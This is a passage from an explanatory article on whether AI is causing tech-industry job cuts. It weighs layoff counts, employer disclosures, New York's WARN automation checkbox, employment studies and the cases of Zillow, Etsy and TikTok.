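A layoff count includes the jobs that companies cut but doesn't subtract the ones they create. If a company lays off 1,000 people and hires 1,000 others, the count rises by 1,000 and the company's headcount stays the same. Zillow's January exits were not layoffs, but their effect on headcount was similar because the company refilled most of the jobs. Oracle was still hiring for AI and data centre roles while it made its September cuts.

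The count also leaves out what happened to people after they were laid off. Someone who loses a job at Meta and starts at another tech company a month later still counts as one layoff. If the second company lays them off in the same year, they count twice.

Employment can also fall with few layoffs if companies stop replacing people who leave. Simon thinks slower hiring is the bigger change in tech, with the hiring rate falling month after month. *U.S. employers cut more jobs in November than they added* (Horsley and Martin, 2026) describes something similar in the wider economy, where new applications for unemployment benefits had dropped to their lowest level in decades even as employers cut more jobs than they created.

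Payroll data are a better guide to the net change. US employment in the information sector fell by 342,000 jobs, or 11 percent, from 3.115 million in November 2022 to 2.773 million in April 2026, according to official figures used in Careeronaut's *The US Information sector has lost 342,000 jobs since November 2022* (2026). Layoffs.fyi has recorded more than 645,000 layoffs since 2022.

Subtracting the drop in payrolls from the layoff count doesn't give the number of people rehired, because the layoffs are worldwide and the payroll figure is American. The government's information sector also includes film studios, publishers and broadcasters, and leaves out chip makers and most online retailers. Still, the payroll figures confirm that employment in a large part of the American tech industry shrank over those years, which a layoff count alone could not establish.

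## Can anyone tell whether AI caused a job cut?

Outsiders usually can't tell whether AI caused a job cut, because the facts that would settle the question are mostly in companies' internal budgets and staffing plans. Public evidence can rule out some explanations and make others more likely. National employment data can show a change across a whole occupation, but not why one employer cut a particular job.

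The question is hard to answer partly because "caused" is ambiguous. It is useful to ask how many of the jobs would have been cut without AI. If a company lays off 500 people and would have laid off 400 without AI, then AI accounts for 100 of the job losses, even though it wasn't the main cause of the layoffs.

### How AI can lead to a cut

There are at least five ways this can happen, and each should leave different evidence.

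| What happens | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Software does the work of the people who leave | The same tasks continue at a similar volume, with software doing them | Contractors, another office or remaining staff take over the tasks, or the work stops |
| Fewer people can do the same work | Output per person rose in the affected teams before the cut, and total output held up afterwards | Output falls, or the company soon refills the jobs |
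| Managers cut jobs because they expect such gains | Staffing plans from before the cut assume future gains from AI | The plans arrive at the same headcount without AI |
| Money moves from pay to AI | A budget reduces headcount to pay for AI | AI spending is small, or the company could easily afford both |
| Customers switch to AI products | Sales fall mainly where AI offers an alternative | Sales grow, or fall just as much where AI offers none |

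Most people probably think of direct replacement when they hear that AI caused a layoff. In early 2024 Carol Tomé, chief executive of the delivery company UPS, said that new technology, including AI, had helped make possible the largest layoffs in the company's history. Her example, reported by Fortune (2024), was that machine learning let salespeople put together proposals without asking pricing experts. UPS could check this claim by counting how many proposals went to the experts before and after salespeople started using the technology.

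A company can automate tasks without cutting jobs. Andy Challenger, an executive at Challenger, Gray & Christmas, described a large company that uses AI to answer its employees' questions about benefits. Its personnel staff now spend more time talking to people about their careers, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). Linking a layoff to automation would also require showing that the software freed up enough time to make the jobs unnecessary.

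Job cuts are harder to trace to higher productivity because AI doesn't take over anyone's whole job. If ten engineers each get 25 percent more done, eight of them can do what ten did before. That makes it possible to lay off two people, but managers could also keep all ten and build more. So Wacksman's remark about Zillow's code output is weak evidence about whether AI caused the company's job cuts.

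Companies can cut jobs because they expect gains from AI, even if those gains never come. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote in a public memo that the company planned to "reduce our total corporate workforce as we get efficiency gains" from AI. Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026* lists Amazon because of that memo, but a plan to cut staff isn't evidence that software has replaced anyone. If a company cuts jobs because it expects such gains and then has to refill them, AI still caused the original cut. Refilled jobs count against the first two explanations in the table but not the third.

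A company can cut jobs to pay for AI even if the AI can't do the work of the people who leave. Andy Challenger argued in April 2026 that the money for these roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was taking over the roles. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the bank Goldman Sachs estimates companies worldwide will invest more than $1 trillion in AI in 2026. The same spending also creates jobs, though some are temporary. Goldman put employment in construction work linked to data centres 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022, and those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

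Oracle may have cut jobs for more than one of these reasons. It said in its annual report that deploying AI across its operations has "resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce", which suggests replacement or higher productivity. Oracle was also hiring for its data centres, so it may also have been moving money there. A statement in an annual report deserves more weight than a remark to a journalist, since investors can sue over false statements. But Oracle gave no number, so we can't tell from the statement how many of its roughly 21,000 departures had anything to do with AI.

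AI can also lead to job cuts at a company that doesn't use it. A translation agency might lay people off because its clients have started using chatbots. If it lost orders for routine manuals but kept its courtroom work, AI would be a more convincing explanation than a weak economy.

### Why companies might exaggerate or deny it

A company that blames AI for a layoff can present itself as modern and efficient, which sounds better to investors than admitting that sales are weak or that it hired too many people. Lichtenberg reports that among information technology companies in the Russell 3000, a broad US share index, more than half of those that had published third-quarter results mentioned AI and labour together on their earnings calls.

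Critics call it "AI washing" when companies exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in February 2026 that some companies were blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, but that AI was also displacing some workers. He told CNBC-TV18 that he didn't know the proportions, according to Fortune. Altman sells AI and has reasons to play down public fear of it, so his remark is more useful as a description of the problem than as evidence of its size.

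In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue that the engineering layoffs blamed on AI are largely AI washing. They chose software engineering because AI's abilities are most advanced there, so replacement should show up there early. They cite New York's layoff notices, none of which named automation as a cause. The notices are some evidence about past layoffs, but they offer little support for the prediction that AI won't replace engineers, because coding tools keep improving.

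Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour data firm Lightcast, likewise told Human Resources Director that the data don't show AI replacing workers "en masse". AI could still have caused many thousands of job losses in a country where employers announced almost 700,000 cuts in eleven months.

Others think companies hide AI's role. Sarah Rodehorst, chief executive of the personnel technology company Onwards HR, said in an interview excerpted in the company's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) that there was "real reputational risk" in attributing a layoff to AI. At UPS, Tomé credited AI, but a spokesperson later said that AI wasn't replacing workers and that executives had made no explicit connection between AI and the layoffs on the earnings call.

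Admitting that automation caused job cuts can also hurt morale. Employees who expect software to take their jobs may leave or be reluctant to help the company introduce it. Andy Challenger advises executives to check whether staff feel less connected to their company because of AI.

Legal risk gives companies another reason not to say that AI caused a job cut. A New York bill would cover job losses that AI caused "in whole or in substantial part". Employers would have to give affected workers a 90-day transition with continued pay or retraining, and wilful violations could cost up to $10,000 a day, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). The bill was only a proposal in May 2026, but a cautious lawyer might already advise a company not to describe a layoff as automation.

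These incentives don't cancel out, because they depend on the audience. A statement is more credible when it goes against what the audience wants to hear. For example, an executive who told investors that AI had not made the company more efficient would give up a chance to impress them, and a company that told the state it had automated jobs would invite criticism. Etsy's denial is less credible by this standard, because it went to employees and the press, and its sellers already distrusted AI.

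### The cuts that employers blame on AI

US-based employers cited AI for 142,393 announced job cuts from January to November 2026, or 21 percent of all announced cuts, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). The figures come from the monthly Challenger report, which records the reasons employers give but doesn't check whether they are true.

In the same months of 2025, employers cited AI for 54,694 cuts, or just under 5 percent of all announced cuts. The number rose 2.6-fold, while the share more than quadrupled. The share rose faster because total announced cuts fell by 41 percent. If total cuts had stayed at their 2025 level, AI's share would have been about 12 percent.

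The count was very uneven over the year.

| Period in 2026 | Cuts blamed on AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| January–July | 112,713 | 24 percent |
| August–September | about 7,300 | about 8 percent |
| October | 1,265 | 3 percent |
| November | about 21,000 | 28 percent |

(The August–September and November numbers are calculated from the published totals and percentages.)

May accounted for 38,579 of these cuts, more than a quarter of the eleven-month total. By October the monthly figure had fallen by 97 percent. AI's ability to do people's jobs did not fall that much over the summer, so the swings more likely reflect when a few large employers announced layoffs and how they chose to explain them.

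The employers naming AI also changed. Andy Challenger said that in November they included insurers and consumer products makers, which were tying automation to long-term plans. One consumer products maker, Procter & Gamble, announced that month that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, Blumenfeld reported. If such a plan depends on automation, much of the expected gain is years away, so the count will include the cuts long before anyone can check whether the technology worked.

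AI was a leading reason for job cuts in 2026, but not the most common one. Lichtenberg reports 130,531 cuts blamed on market and economic conditions, apparently through the end of October, when AI's total was about 121,000. Employers blamed a third of November's cuts on economic conditions, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), which would keep that reason ahead of AI.

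In a similar count over a longer period, Goldman's economists found 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, an average of about 5,000 a month. Lichtenberg points out that the count leaves out hiring freezes, vacancies that companies never advertise, and teams that shrink as people leave.

For a single company, a tally like this shows only whether the company named AI as a reason for its cuts. Zillow and Etsy said AI didn't drive their layoffs, so their roughly 720 cuts presumably fall under other reasons, even if AI played some part. The total also includes any cuts that companies wrongly blame on AI.

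### New York's question about automation

Since March 2025, New York's form for a WARN notice has included a box for employers to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoff. An employer that ticks it must name the technology.

No employer ticked the box in the first year. GovTech's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* counted more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers. The employers included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which had discussed adopting AI, according to HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026). Giella's December article still reports no notice that cites AI.

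Zero is lower than employers' statements elsewhere would suggest. If employers filing notices in New York had blamed AI for the same share of cuts as employers did nationally in 2025, they would have attributed about 1,300 of the 28,300 job losses to it. The comparison is rough because a handful of large employers account for much of the national AI total and may have cut few jobs in New York. Still, it suggests that some employers cite AI more freely in public announcements than on a state form.

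There are also innocent explanations. GovTech describes the question as compulsory, but National Law Review notes that the state never amended the law, so employers may think answering is optional. The form also gives little guidance on what counts as automation or whether AI has to be the only cause. Some employers may conclude that a chatbot saving each employee an hour a day doesn't qualify.

Employers also had a reason not to tick the box. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) identified their reluctance as an obstacle before the question appeared on the form. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted by Giella, said that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

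If an employer answered yes on the form, that would be strong evidence about that one company, because employers have no obvious reason to admit it. A no is much weaker evidence, and the form doesn't cover layoffs too small to require a notice.

Other states are starting to ask employers whether AI caused layoffs too. Connecticut's rule on layoff notices took effect in October 2026. California's governor signed a similar law on 30 September, and from July 2027 employers there must disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff. The state will publish a quarterly summary. But Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the law doesn't change the penalties or the size thresholds, so smaller cuts will still go unreported.

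New York's legislature has passed a broader measure, the AI Labor Information Act, which would require private employers to report how AI is affecting their workforce. It was awaiting the governor's signature in late August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

US senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley have proposed a bill requiring companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. Hawley says AI is already replacing American workers and cites predictions that it could push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within five years. Those predictions aren't evidence of why companies have already cut jobs. The reports required by the bill would be better evidence, though they would still depend on employers' honesty.

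### What employment data show

Economists can use employment data instead of relying on employers' explanations. The usual method, according to Brookings, a research institute in Washington, is to match a score for each occupation's exposure to AI with records of how many people work in it. An exposed occupation is one with many tasks that AI could do or speed up. If employment falls more in exposed occupations than in others, AI is a possible reason.

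The best-known study of this kind is *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, by the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). It used records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of American workers up to June 2026, and found no widespread loss of jobs across the economy. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

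The 19 percent is the gap between two groups, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of these jobs disappeared. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of young people fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. If both groups started at 100, they ended at 89 and 110, and 89 is 19 percent less than 110. A young person who couldn't find an office job and became a care worker instead would widen the gap, because the exposed group would have one fewer worker and the other group one more.

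The main alternative explanation is that interest rates rose in 2022 and companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic stopped. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other studies found weaker hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022. That timing casts doubt on AI as the cause, since ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year.

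Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. The gap also remains when they leave out technology companies and computer occupations, and when they adjust for remote work. The declines occurred mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them, which would not be expected if interest rates were the only cause.

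The researchers don't claim to have proved that AI was the cause. The gap shrinks when they adjust for education, and it is larger in their ADP sample than in national surveys. Some of the gap also appeared before generative AI was widely used. When they adjust for each firm's overall changes in hiring, the results point the same way but depend more on the details of the method. AI probably explains some of the gap, given where it appears and how it has grown, but the study can't establish how much.

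Goldman, by contrast, does find an effect on overall employment. In June 2026 it used a model to estimate AI's net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects. In its latest tracker, it also found a statistically significant link between higher AI adoption and weaker job growth outside manufacturing. This is a correlation, and industries that adopted AI quickly may have been slowing for other reasons. The two findings can be reconciled, because 11,000 jobs a month is about 132,000 a year, less than 0.1 percent of all American payroll jobs, and few people would call that widespread displacement.

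The New York Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, surveyed companies in and around New York City in August 2025. Very few reported laying anyone off because of AI, although many more were using it than a year before. They were more likely to retrain staff than to lay them off. Some had reduced hiring because of AI, while others had hired people who knew how to use it. The bank publishes only combined results, so companies had less reason to protect their image than when they file a public notice. But the surveys came before most of the layoffs that employers have blamed on AI, and the companies surveyed expected AI to lead to more layoffs.

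The Stanford researchers also concluded that employers were mainly hiring fewer young people rather than losing more of them. Much of AI's effect may therefore not show up in layoffs.

None of these studies can explain a cut at one company, because they compare averages across many employers. Even if AI had a strong average effect, many individual layoffs would have nothing to do with it. The studies can only make an explanation somewhat more or less plausible. For example, the people on Zillow's Washington list were mostly senior, whereas the Stanford gap is among workers aged 22 to 25. Zillow's layoffs therefore look unlike the national pattern, but its decision to hire fewer people could fit it well.

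### Applying the tests to the three companies

**Zillow.** If AI contributed to the cuts, it most likely did so by raising productivity or by leading managers to expect that it would. Direct replacement by AI doesn't explain the jobs Zillow was relocating or contracting out, and the company's growing revenue makes it less likely that it was losing customers to AI rivals. Determining AI's role would require knowing whether Zillow's staffing plan assumed that AI would let fewer people do the work, and how many jobs the company would have cut or left unfilled without that assumption.

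**Etsy.** The strongest argument that AI was involved is that Etsy wanted to spend more of its payroll on machine learning specialists. Its cash makes a simple shortage of money a less likely cause, and its rising sales make competition from AI products less likely too. We lack a list of the 220 jobs it cut to compare with the jobs it fills next. If Etsy replaces general product and engineering staff with machine learning specialists, AI changed whom it wanted to employ. If most of the jobs stay empty and Etsy releases as many improvements as before, higher productivity becomes a more likely explanation, though Etsy could also have had more staff than it needed.

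Direct replacement by AI is most plausible for TikTok's moderators, because software already did part of their work and the company's Dublin plan included automation. To confirm it, outsiders would need TikTok to disclose how many posts people reviewed before and after the cuts, and how much of the remaining review moved to other offices or suppliers. If people elsewhere review nearly as many posts as before, relocation explains most of the cut. If the number of human reviews fell sharply while the volume of posts held steady, software probably took over much of the work. These figures wouldn't explain the Bellevue cuts. Outsiders would first need to know what happened to the e-commerce work there.
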